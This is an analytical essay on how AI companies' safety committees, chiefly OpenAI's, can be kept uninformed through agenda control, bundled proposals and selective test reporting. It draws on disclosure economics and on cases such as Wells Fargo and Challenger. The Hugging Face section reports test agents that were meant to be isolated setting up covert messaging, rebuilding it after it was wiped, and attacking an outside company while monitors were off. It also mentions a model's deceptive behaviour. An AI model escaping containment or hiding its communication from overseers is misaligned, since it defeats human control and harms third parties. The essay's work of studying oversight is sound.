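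The verdict was that Musk had sued too late. The court made no finding on whether Altman misled the board, and it might not have made one even if Musk had filed in time, since his claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Neither OpenAI nor the directors can fairly cite the case as proof of whether the board had all the information it needed.

The testimony is still stronger evidence than the podcast, because the witnesses gave it under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could question them. But it is partial, because Musk's side chose to offer Toner's deposition and an expert witness for Musk had to work from facts that Musk's lawyers supplied. The expert, David Schizer, is a former dean of Columbia Law School who charged $1,500 an hour. He testified that a chief executive's failure to give the board complete and reliable information would be unacceptable, assuming that it happened.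 Few people would disagree with that, and the dispute is over whether it happened.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's current safety committee, the SSC, had earlier declined to say whether it had ever held up a release. At the trial, he testified that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data before the final review had caused delays on other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company. The group Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony in its September report (Not For Private Gain, 2026) and calls it encouraging, but notes that the reasons and dates remain secret.

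The SSC evidently hears about major models before launch and can slow their release. This is a clear improvement on finding out from Twitter, although Kolter can only report on the releases that reached his committee.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

Management knows a launch is coming because it sets the date. But somebody has to notice an incident and realise that it matters before anyone can tell the committee.

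The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 developed over about two months. Not For Private Gain pieced together most of the timeline from what OpenAI and its researchers later disclosed. The dates of the attack and its discovery come from OpenAI's technical report and press coverage.

- 12 May: Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to exchange messages on an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed such communication at some point in May but didn't understand its significance.
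- 27 June: Staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the company's evaluation of its models' hacking abilities. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- 4 July: The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, and the rebuilding wiped the message board as a side effect.
- 7 July: The company resumed its cyber evaluations. Within three days of losing the message board, the agents had found another way to communicate.
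- 11 to 13 July: Agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.
- 20 July: OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

As of September 2026, there was no public information on when the SSC first heard about any of this. Not For Private Gain says it doesn't know whether the committee played any role in the events before the attack, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier failures to contain the agents. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee the investigation, but that doesn't explain what the committee knew or did in the weeks before the discovery.

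Under the restructuring agreements, OpenAI must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and the first is due around October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the report to explain how it kept the SSC informed as the incidents came to light, and what the committee did in response.

If nobody told the SSC until late July, the most likely explanation for the silence in May is that the staff who saw the messages thought they were a curiosity and weren't concealing anything. That is harder to believe of 27 June, when responders had connected the activity to a particular evaluation and made a decision about it. If the committee had heard that day, it would have had two weeks before the attack began. It might well have accepted the advice to carry on, but it could at least have asked who was watching the agents.

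The decision to resume testing on 7 July was more like a launch, because OpenAI knew that agents had just crashed a server and chose to restart the same kind of evaluation. The SSC's approval right over safety and security extends to model development, so the restart arguably needed its consent. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". The company may regard restarting a test as routine.

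Management may also have lacked the information itself. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's disclosures strongly suggest the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. This may be right, but the list above makes the attack look easier to foresee than it was, because it leaves out the odd events that led to nothing serious. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A committee of part-time directors can't investigate each of them, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has dedicated staff to do so.

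A narrower rule might work better, one that requires management to tell the SSC whenever an agent gets out of its assigned environment or staff decide to continue a test after finding something they can't explain. Staff can recognise both events when they happen, without having to predict how serious they will become. Based on the published dates, the second condition would probably have produced a notice on 27 June.

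### Axon's ethics board and Meta's Oversight Board

Two bodies outside the frontier AI companies have had similar trouble, and both complained about it publicly while still serving or as they were leaving.

Axon, which makes Taser stun weapons, had an AI ethics board of outside experts who could advise but not veto. In 2022 the company asked the board about a limited trial in which police would use drones carrying Tasers, and the board voted 8 to 4 against it. A few weeks later, on 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced the much larger idea of placing such drones inside schools. Nine members resigned and wrote that, before the announcement, they had pleaded with the company to pull back.

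The notice came so late that members knew enough to object but had no time to study the proposal, which differed in important ways from the one they had spent months on. The earlier consultation may have made things worse, because an outsider who knew that Axon's ethics board had discussed Taser drones could easily have assumed that it had examined this plan. Smith paused the project within days. He said that he had meant to start a public conversation, not announce a product launch, and that he regretted that members had left before the company could address their questions.

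The resignations worked better than a formal vote had, but they worked because the members were well known and the public could easily understand and dislike the idea. A safety committee that resigned over an obscure test result might not get the same reaction, and the company would then have lost the people who knew about the result.

Facebook, now Meta, created its Oversight Board to rule on whether particular posts and accounts should stay up. The company also ran a programme called cross-check, which gave posts by certain prominent users an extra review before the usual rules took effect. Facebook didn't mention cross-check when it referred its suspension of Donald Trump to the board in January 2021. The board learned of the programme only after it asked whether Trump's accounts had been subject to the ordinary rules. It then recommended that Facebook explain the programme, and the company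 answered that cross-check applied to a "small number of decisions".

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing leaked documents, that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The following month, the Oversight Board wrote that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". The company accepted that its phrase could mislead, but explained that the number was small compared with the millions of decisions it made every day.

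Facebook failed the board twice. It did not mention cross-check in its original referral, and the board learned of the program by asking a good question. Facebook's later answer was misleading, though the company could defend it as literally true. Further questions might not have exposed that, because the board had no figures of its own to compare with the answer, but documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee, did. Facebook afterwards asked the board for a formal opinion on cross-check and agreed to share documents about it, and the board published its criticisms in December 2022.

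## Who decides what needs review and which options are offered

Whoever controls a committee's agenda decides whether a matter needs review and, if so, which options the committee can choose from. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without a review because nobody brought the test to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). The DSB couldn't use its authority on a test it didn't know about.

### New model, update, preview or internal use

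Suppose OpenAI trains a released model further and it gets noticeably better at finding security holes. The company could treat the result as a new model, an update, a preview for selected customers or a tool for its own engineers. What triggers a review depends on which of these the company chooses, even though the software is the same.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a new frontier model for outside users needs review. A preview probably does too, because the framework has no exception for small or experimental releases. An update needs review if it brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", or if new conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune the model, mean the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. A tool for employees needs review if it is a significant agent (a system that acts on its own) and substantially more capable than earlier systems.

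OpenAI gives no numbers for "significant" or "substantial", and the condition for updates is partly circular. The company promises its full set of automated tests only for models that the framework covers, but someone must already have an idea of how much an update has improved the model to know whether the framework covers it. According to a footnote, a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High danger threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly, and a team that doesn't check for such growth will have no such reason.

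Under the framework's general test, ten small updates that together bring a model close to a new danger threshold should trigger a review even if none is significant alone. This makes gradual growth less of a loophole, but only if someone tracks the updates' combined effect.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether an update needs review when the case is ambiguous, and its chair has the final word within the group. But the SAG considers such a case only if someone on a product or research team first thinks it is ambiguous. A SAG decision that an update needs no review should be recorded, but a team's decision not to ask the SAG may not be, which would make it hard for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to review.

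Some filter is unavoidable. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was deploying models more often than ever, and part-time directors would learn little from reviewing minor updates every week. To check the filter without reviewing everything, the committee could get a list of all changes released without review and examine a few of them. If a company exempted 40 changes in a quarter and 2 of them should have been reviewed, a committee that examined 10 at random would have a 44% chance of catching at least one of the two. Examining 20 would raise the chance to 76%.

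### The GPT-4 Turbo dispute

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in video testimony at the 2026 trial that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more capable version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023.

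Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then general counsel. She testified that his account did not match Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu sobre padrões* (2026). Kwon reportedly replied to her that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman's Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report* takes this quote from a New Yorker investigation.

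The evidence that Kwon disagreed with Altman is fairly good. The lower-case "sam" looks like it comes from a typed message, which would have been written at the time rather than recalled more than two years later. However, the New Yorker's account draws on Ilya Sutskever's memos to the board, and Sutskever got much of his material from Murati, so the memos and her testimony aren't independent. Murati also now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. But Khaleej Times reported that she testified she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023, so she was not simply building a case for his removal.

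Kwon's words could fit either a lie by Altman or a misunderstanding. A lawyer might say that no contract strictly requires a review, and a chief executive in a hurry might repeat this as "legal says we don't need one". At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman whether he had a history of being "deceptive" in business, according to Bloomberg Government. Altman doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, beyond his general denial that he was trying to deceive the board.

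Molo contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati's reported testimony supports only the second claim. Again assuming that Molo's facts were right, David Schizer, Musk's governance expert, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

Whatever Altman meant, a statement like this would stop most people from asking further, because engineers don't usually reopen a question they think the lawyers have settled. Murati could go to Kwon because she was a senior executive, while an outside director might never have heard of the question. The statement also turns a safety question into a legal one. Lawyers can judge whether a contract or policy requires a review, but not whether the model is dangerous enough to need one. A company could avoid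 such disputes fairly easily by making every exemption invalid until the person granting it has signed it and sent the committee a copy.

### The three GPT-4 enhancements

Directors may also leave a matter alone because they think reviewers have already dealt with it. Altman reportedly told the board that the DSB had approved three GPT-4 enhancements when it had approved only one, which could have had this effect. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account, which comes from reporting by Keach Hagey (2025).

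In the New Yorker's version, as relayed by Gizmodo, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved GPT-4, but this turned out to be a misrepresentation when a board member asked for documentation of the approvals. This is probably the same episode that Hagey describes. Hagey's account is more specific, and anyone with access to the DSB's decisions from that winter could check it.

The director who asked for the documents didn't need any technical knowledge. An approval is hard evidence in the sense used earlier, because it either exists or it doesn't, and a board could require management to attach the written decision whenever it reports an approval. Without the documents, the directors would also have missed that the safety body had approved one of the three enhancements but not the other two. That difference would have given them an obvious question to ask.

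### Internal use in OpenAI's two frameworks

Models can do harm before any customer uses them, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. Since May 2026 OpenAI has had two documents that deal with such risks, the Preparedness Framework and the newer Frontier Governance Framework. Not For Private Gain calls the newer one a "watered-down version" of the other, partly because it largely applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. The two texts mostly support this criticism of its scope.

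| Situation | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier model for outside users | Applies | Applies if the model meets the legal definitions |
| Update to a released model | Applies if capabilities grow unexpectedly or the old reports no longer fit | OpenAI may run lighter tests; in the EU, it updates the model's report if the case for accepting the risk is materially weaker |
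| Use by employees only | Applies to significant agents that substantially advance the frontier | Applies "in some cases", to risks from circumventing oversight |
| Model still in development | Applies from a chosen checkpoint if forecasts justify it; a Critical model needs safeguards at this stage | Risk assessment "may take place" at this stage |

The Preparedness Framework also covers internal use only in part. Not For Private Gain cites a section on models that are at the Critical level or that OpenAI expects to reach it. At the High level, only the cybersecurity category requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend) before large-scale internal deployment. For biological and chemical capabilities, safeguards against misuse are required only before external deployment.

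Even so, the 2025 text was an improvement on this point. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that April, a critic welcomed the framework's prominent coverage of misalignment during internal deployment, but thought it wasn't much of a commitment because the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) analysed which actions the framework demands, encourages or allows, and concluded that it guarantees no mitigation practices. If this is right, having a model within the framework's scope doesn't ensure that anyone makes it safer, though it should at least produce a report that the SSC could ask for.

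Calling OpenAI's 2026 framework "watered-down" is also unfair in some respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the older Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also adds harmful manipulation, which the older framework doesn't track. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices beyond what the law requires. But according to Not For Private Gain, the newer framework is the one OpenAI can be penalized for violating under California law. OpenAI therefore has a stronger legal reason to follow the newer framework, even though it covers less internal use.

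The newer framework gives the SSC a clearer role when the rules change. OpenAI must present material updates to it to the committee for oversight and publish them, with its justification, within 30 days. Changes to the Preparedness Framework go to the SAG for a recommendation and then to the executives for a decision. This matters because OpenAI is rewriting that document, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reported. Under the 2025 text, the executives could decide the new review triggers by themselves. The SSC's approval right ought to cover those triggers, though the right's exact scope isn't public.

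Neither framework requires staff to tell the SSC about an incident. Under the newer one, staff assess whether an event qualifies as an AI safety incident, decide how severe it is and notify "appropriate internal teams".

In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review that takes place before internal deployment. This is a better trigger for internal use than the older wording, because staff can easily tell when employees are about to start using a model for practical work. It helps less with decisions made within the research stage. When OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, a few days before the Hugging Face attack, the models did not move to a new stage, so this trigger would not have required a review.

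### One proposal or nothing

Once a matter reaches the committee, management can still influence the result by choosing what to propose. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, officials who want a large budget offer voters a single figure. If the voters reject it, spending falls back to a level that doesn't depend on the proposal. Voters who find this fallback too low will accept a budget well above what they would have chosen.

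Suppose the scope of a release can range from 0 (no release) to 10 (everyone gets the model with all its features). The committee prefers 4 and management prefers 10. The committee dislikes each option in proportion to its distance from 4, and it can only accept or refuse.

If refusal means no release, it leaves a scope of 0, which is 4 points below what the committee wants. A scope of 8 is 4 points above, so the committee accepts anything up to 8, and management proposes 8. (The committee is indifferent at exactly 8, so a careful executive would ask for slightly less.) The committee ends up with twice the scope it wanted, even though it has an absolute veto and full information.

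Now suppose that a limited release at 3 stays in place if the committee refuses. That is 1 point from the committee's preference of 4, so the committee accepts nothing above 5. Management prefers 10 in both cases, but the result falls from 8 to 5 because the fallback is closer to what the committee wants.

In general, if the fallback r is below 4, management can get 8 − r. The worse refusal is for the committee, the more management gets, so executives have a reason to make refusal look drastic. The outcome depends on the fallback the committee believes it faces. If a limited release at 3 is possible but the papers mention only cancellation, the committee will accept 8 when it should have stopped at 5, even if every test result in the papers is accurate.

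The fallback can also be wider than the committee wants. If a preview has already taken the scope to 6, the committee can refuse a wider launch, but refusing won't reduce the scope to the 4 it prefers. A preview that escapes review can therefore limit what the committee can achieve later. Management might prefer 8, which it could have had if there had been no preview, but 6 is still more than the committee would have chosen. The preview could be withdrawn, but that becomes harder once customers rely on the product.

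The example also assumes that too wide a release is as bad as too narrow a release. A cautious committee is harder to exploit in this way. If each point above 4 is twice as bad as a point below it, the committee accepts at most 6 when the fallback is 0, and at most 4.5 when the fallback is 3.

Refusal is also final in the example, whereas a company can usually come back the next week with a smaller proposal. A committee that expects this can turn down 8 and wait. Management's best response is to point to a deadline, such as a launch event or a competitor's release, that makes a delay look like a cancellation. The committee should find out whether the deadline is real or just a date the company picked.

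### Bundles and the power to amend

Management can also combine proposals into a single vote. Suppose a release contains a cheaper model, worth 3 to the committee, and unrestricted access to hacking tools, worth −2. The committee approves the bundle because it is worth 1 overall. If it could vote on each part separately, it would approve only the cheaper model and gain 3.

Some parts of a proposal can't be voted on separately. A model's skills are all stored in one set of weights, the numbers that training produces, so nobody can delete its knowledge of hacking the way a legislature deletes a clause from a bill. The conditions of release are easier to separate, because the company can often decide separately who gets the model, which tools it can use and when access widens. A committee therefore has reason to be suspicious when it is asked for a single yes or no on all of these.

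The power to amend proposals deals with both problems. In the first example, a committee with this power can change management's 8 to 4, so the fallback no longer matters. The SSC has something close to this power because it can require safeguards as well as halt a release. It can, for example, approve a model on condition that only vetted users get the hacking tools. This makes it considerably stronger than a committee that can only say yes or no.

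The SSC can also draw on an appendix to the Preparedness Framework for possible amendments, such as identity checks, limits on how much each user can do, and gradual expansion to wider groups. The SAG may have proposed other options for the particular model, but if the executives reject a narrower release, the framework doesn't require them to tell the SSC that anyone suggested it.

A committee also needs to know more to amend a proposal than to refuse it. If it wants to move from 8 to 4, it has to know that 4 is technically possible and roughly how much expense and delay it would involve. If management replies that vetting users would take six months, the directors may not be able to judge whether that is true. The SSC could ask for every release paper to include at least one narrower option, with the SAG's opinion of it and an estimate of the delay by the engineers who would do the work.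 Management might still include a deliberately bad alternative to make its preferred option look good, so the committee should also be able to propose its own option and have staff estimate the cost and delay.

Zico Kolter has testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) delayed some models, but it isn't public whether the committee has ever changed the scope of a release.

### How often company boards see alternatives

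Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, in *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), studied the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. Boards saw only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of the issues, took an initiative of their own on 8.1%, and disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time.

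These boards were not completely passive. In 63% of the meetings, the board asked for more information, took an initiative or didn't vote in line with the chief executive. This figure is much higher than the others because one meeting covers several issues.

The 2.5% may understate the boards' influence, since chief executives may have dropped plans that they expected the board to oppose. The 99% could also have arisen without management trying to limit the board's choices, since many agenda items, such as approving the accounts, have no serious alternative, and management may have discussed other options with directors privately. The study didn't measure how far the single option was from what the board would have chosen, so it can't show that management was getting 8 when the board wanted 4.

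None of the eleven companies was an AI developer, and a safety committee makes fewer and larger decisions than their boards did. A release also almost always has a narrower version that the committee could consider. Kolter's testimony suggests that the SSC asks for more information fairly often, but its rate can't be compared with the 8% without knowing how many releases it reviewed. The finding about single options is probably the most likely to apply to safety committees, because at AI companies too, the people who want a proposal approved usually write the paper on it. A safety committee could check whether it applies by counting in its own minutes how many release papers included a narrower option and how often the committee chose one.

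## Selective evidence in the papers a committee receives

A safety committee can consider the right question and a fair range of options and still decide badly because its papers omit relevant evidence. For example, a model might do badly on four out of five safety tests, and the papers might report only the fifth. The reported result would be correct, so a director who checked it against the test logs would find no mistake.

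Economists studied this problem long before anyone tested AI models for danger. They usually considered a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who doesn't, and their first answer was optimistic.

### Why silence should reveal bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom imagined a salesman who can withhold any of the data about his product but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can check. If the buyer can tell that something is missing, she assumes it is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

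The same reasoning applies to a committee. Suppose each model has a danger score from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and management always knows the score and wants the committee to think it is low. If management revealed only scores below 0.2, the average unrevealed score would be 0.6, and the committee would assume 0.6 whenever it heard nothing. Management would then want to reveal a 0.5, since silence makes that model look worse than it is. But once it reveals everything below 0.6, the average unrevealed score rises to 0.8, so it would want to reveal a 0.7 as well. This continues until the committee takes silence to mean the worst possible score. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, calls this process unravelling and illustrates it with students who choose whether to reveal their grades.

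The argument depends on several conditions:

- Management has the result, and the committee knows that it does.
- The committee can verify whatever management reveals.
- Revealing the result costs management nothing.
- The committee knows which way management is leaning, notices that a result is missing, and assumes the worst.

Sellers don't reveal everything in practice, and the reasons are a main topic of the survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010).

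Management may withhold a test result because disclosing it would take staff time to document the test or give away a trade secret, but this does only limited damage. If disclosure is as bad for management as adding 0.1 to the danger score, management withholds every result above 0.8. The committee can then work out that a model with no reported result is in the worst fifth, which is probably all it needs to know. It can infer much less from silence when management might not have a result at all.

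### When management may have no result

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. A safety result is similar, because revealing it changes the committee's opinion of the model but not the model itself. According to Smith, Dye's answer is that outsiders can't be sure a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be taken for one who has nothing to report.

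Suppose management has a test result for only 75% of models, so q = 0.75. For the others nobody ran the test, or it broke down. Management reveals any result below a threshold t and otherwise says it has none. A committee that hears "no result" could be in either of two situations:

- Management really has none. The chance of this is 1 − q, and the average danger is 1/2.
- Management is hiding a result above t. The chance of this is q(1 − t), and the average danger is (1 + t)/2.

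Weighting the two averages by their chances gives the danger that the committee should assume when it hears nothing:

(1 − qt²) / (2(1 − qt))

With a result of exactly t, management must be indifferent between revealing it and staying silent, so this expression has to equal t. Multiplying out gives qt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

t = (1 − √(1 − q)) / q

When q is 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and t is 2/3. Management therefore hides a result for 0.75 × 1/3, or a quarter, of all models. Another quarter have no result. Management tells the committee the same thing about both groups, so the committee has to assume a danger of 2/3 for each. The actual danger averages 5/6 for the models with hidden results and 1/2 for the untested ones.

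Selective reporting hurts the committee whether it approves or refuses models with no reported result. If it approves models with an estimated danger of up to 0.7, it approves every model with no reported result, including those with hidden results above 0.7, which it would have refused had it seen them. If its limit is 0.6, it refuses all models with no reported result, including the untested ones, whose average danger of 0.5 it would have accepted.

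| Chance that management has a result | Highest result it reveals | Share of all models with a hidden result | Share of "no result" reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 25% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.83 | 16% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 9% | 90% |

Management hides results most often when q, the committee's probability that results exist, is 0.75. The excuse that there are no results works less well as q rises, but hiding declines only slowly above 0.75. At 0.99, management still hides a result for 9% of models, and it stops hiding results only when q reaches 1.

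A fixed list of required tests can achieve this for the tests on it. If the company has to run them on every model before a vote, the committee knows that the results should exist and can refuse any release without them, which gives management a reason to reveal whatever results it has. The rule can't allow many exceptions, though. If the company can excuse a missing result by saying that the test broke down, q is below 1 again, so the company should have to rerun a broken test before the committee votes.

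An inconclusive test gives management a similar excuse. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, so buyers may think a bad test was inconclusive. To address this, a committee could ask for the raw output of every test that management calls inconclusive.

These models probably overstate how much executives hide. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the theory can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. A chief executive who will face the same directors at the next launch has a similar reason to be open, at least about results the directors are likely to discover.

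### Choosing a test that misses some dangers

Management usually chooses the tests as well, so a committee could see every result and still learn too little. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. If he chose a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. But he can choose one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60%, even though she knows that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

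A safety test can work in the same way. Suppose 30% of models are unsafe, and the committee approves a model only if the risk that it is unsafe is 10% or less. With no test, it refuses everything. With a perfect test, it approves the 70% that are safe. Management prefers a test that passes every safe model and a fraction x of the unsafe ones. The committee will approve the models that pass as long as

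0.3x / (0.7 + 0.3x) ≤ 0.1

So x can be as high as 0.07/0.27, or about 26%. Then 78% of models pass the test and the committee approves them all, including unsafe models that make up nearly 8% of all models tested.

The committee does no better with this test than it would by refusing every model. Its limit of 10% implies that it thinks one unsafe release does as much harm as nine safe ones do good. If each safe release counts as a benefit of 1, then out of 100 models, the 70 safe ones bring a benefit of 70, and the 7.8 unsafe ones that are released do harm of about 70. A perfect test would have produced a net benefit of 70.

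Requiring full reporting wouldn't solve the problem, because management already reports this test in full. The committee knows the result, the design and the 26% miss rate. It can't tell which of the models that pass are unsafe, because nobody ran a test that could show this. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a version in which the sender may conceal results, as long as anything he sends is verifiable and the receiver knows which test he chose. The possible outcomes are the same as when he must report everything, so a duty to disclose makes no difference in their model.

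The committee does better if it sets a standard for the test. If it refused to consider any model whose test missed more than 5% of unsafe models, it would approve at most 1.5 unsafe models per 100. Its gain would be at least 56.5, and management would still prefer this to having every model refused. However, a committee that already thinks the risk is below 10% would approve without any test, so management has no reason to run an informative one unless a rule requires it.

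In practice nobody knows a safety test's miss rate precisely, so management couldn't set it at exactly 26%, and the committee couldn't check it. If the committee believes that the test misses 26% of unsafe models and the true figure is 60%, it will approve 88% of models, and one in five of those will be unsafe. This can happen even if nobody plans to mislead the committee, since a team with little time or money may choose a cheap test that misses many unsafe models.

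Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that researchers must register the design of a drug trial before enrolling patients. This makes it harder to hide a bad result, but it doesn't ensure that the trial checks for the right side effects. A safety committee that registers tests in advance should therefore also ask an expert what each test could miss.

### Are people suspicious enough of silence?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory game. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or stayed silent. A second player guessed the number. The second player earned more when the guess was accurate, and the first earned more when it was high. If the unravelling argument were right, only players who saw a 1 would stay silent.

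The players who knew the number tended to reveal it when it was high and hide it when it was low. How much they hid depended strongly on what they expected the guessers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many guessers were not suspicious enough when the number was hidden, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses.

The guessers had an easier task than a safety committee, because they knew that the other player had seen the number. A committee often can't be sure that a result exists. In the example with q = 0.75, if the committee assumed average danger whenever it heard nothing, management could hide every result above 1/2 instead of only those above 2/3. The share of models with a hidden result would rise from 25% to 37.5%.

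A committee also gets little of the feedback that would make it more suspicious. It considers a few major releases a year and may never find out which papers left something out. Directors with long experience of AI evaluations may be harder to mislead than players in a laboratory, though the experiment doesn't test this. To provide that feedback, someone could compare old papers with the complete test records once a year and tell the committee what was missing.

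### Dismissals at Wells Fargo

Employees at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The Los Angeles city attorney sued over this in May 2015, and the board's risk committee discussed it that month. According to an April 2017 report by the bank's independent directors, the committee heard that 230 employees had lost their jobs but did not receive a company-wide total. The board learned only from settlements with the authorities in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over roughly five years.

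Wells Fargo had more than 260,000 employees, so a director who heard of 230 dismissals could think the trouble was local. A director who heard of 5,300 would have had reason to suspect the sales targets.

Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. According to the US Department of Justice, she helped prepare a memorandum for the risk committee in May 2015, knowing that it would also go to the bank's regulator. The memorandum left out how many employees had been dismissed or had resigned over sales misconduct. It also omitted the fact that her division proactively investigated only a very small percentage of the employees whose activity it had flagged.

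The missing investigation rate may have mattered more than the missing total. Even a complete count of dismissals covers only people whom the bank investigated, so a committee that received the total alone would have learned little about misconduct among everyone else.

When the directors' report appeared in 2017, Tolstedt's lawyer strongly disagreed with its attempt to blame her. The directors had an interest in showing that management had withheld information from them. By their own account, they had known since 2014 that sales practices were a noteworthy risk, and they could have asked for the total sooner. But because of the guilty plea, the omissions from the memorandum are better established than most such accusations.

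### The objection to Challenger's launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stop the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints from sealing properly, and recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice. Thiokol's executives then reversed it, although some of their engineers still objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died.

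The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, found that the people who made the final launch decision didn't know about the recent history of O-ring problems, Thiokol's original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. They had heard that the contractor supported the launch, which was true by then.

Marshall's managers said they had resolved the matter at their own level and didn't need to report it to their superiors. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that they had followed NASA's normal procedures and had not knowingly broken the rules. If so, the procedures were at fault, because they treated a withdrawn objection as if nobody had made it. An AI safety committee could require its papers to include any withdrawn recommendation against release and the reason for the withdrawal.

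The evidence the engineers and managers discussed that evening was also incomplete. They compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The Commission added the flights without damage and found that damage had occurred on all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Leaving out the undamaged flights had hidden this pattern and weakened the case against launching.

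### Choices in reporting AI evaluations

No AI developer seems to have published the papers that its safety committee received before a launch. The known examples of selective or incomplete evidence from AI tests come from public reports and leaderboards, so they show how a company could select evidence but not what it told its committee.

A company can choose which version of a model to test. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which users compare chatbots' answers. The version that Meta released ranked much lower. Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the versions differed, but LMArena said the company should have made this clearer. The leaderboard measures what users like, but an equivalent problem would arise in a test for danger if the tested version were weaker or better behaved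 than the released one.

Testing many versions also lets a company pick the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before launching Llama 4, though LMArena disputed parts of the paper. Suppose each version of a model has a 30% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If a company tests five versions and reports the best result, it has an 83% chance of reporting a pass. Milgrom's buyer would assume the other four had failed, but only if she knew they existed.

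Anthropic was more open about an awkward result in May 2025. In its public report on Claude Opus 4, it disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early version of the model and advised against releasing it because of its deceptive behaviour. Anthropic wrote that it had since largely fixed the problem. A committee reading the report would still need to know whether Apollo had repeated its tests on the final version.

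A fixed list of tests can leave out a risk if it has no category for it. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the categories it tracks and said it would handle that risk in other ways, such as usage policies. The public framework also governs the internal Capabilities Report, so since then a report could cover everything the framework requires and contain nothing about persuasion. A committee that wants results from persuasion tests has to ask for them separately.

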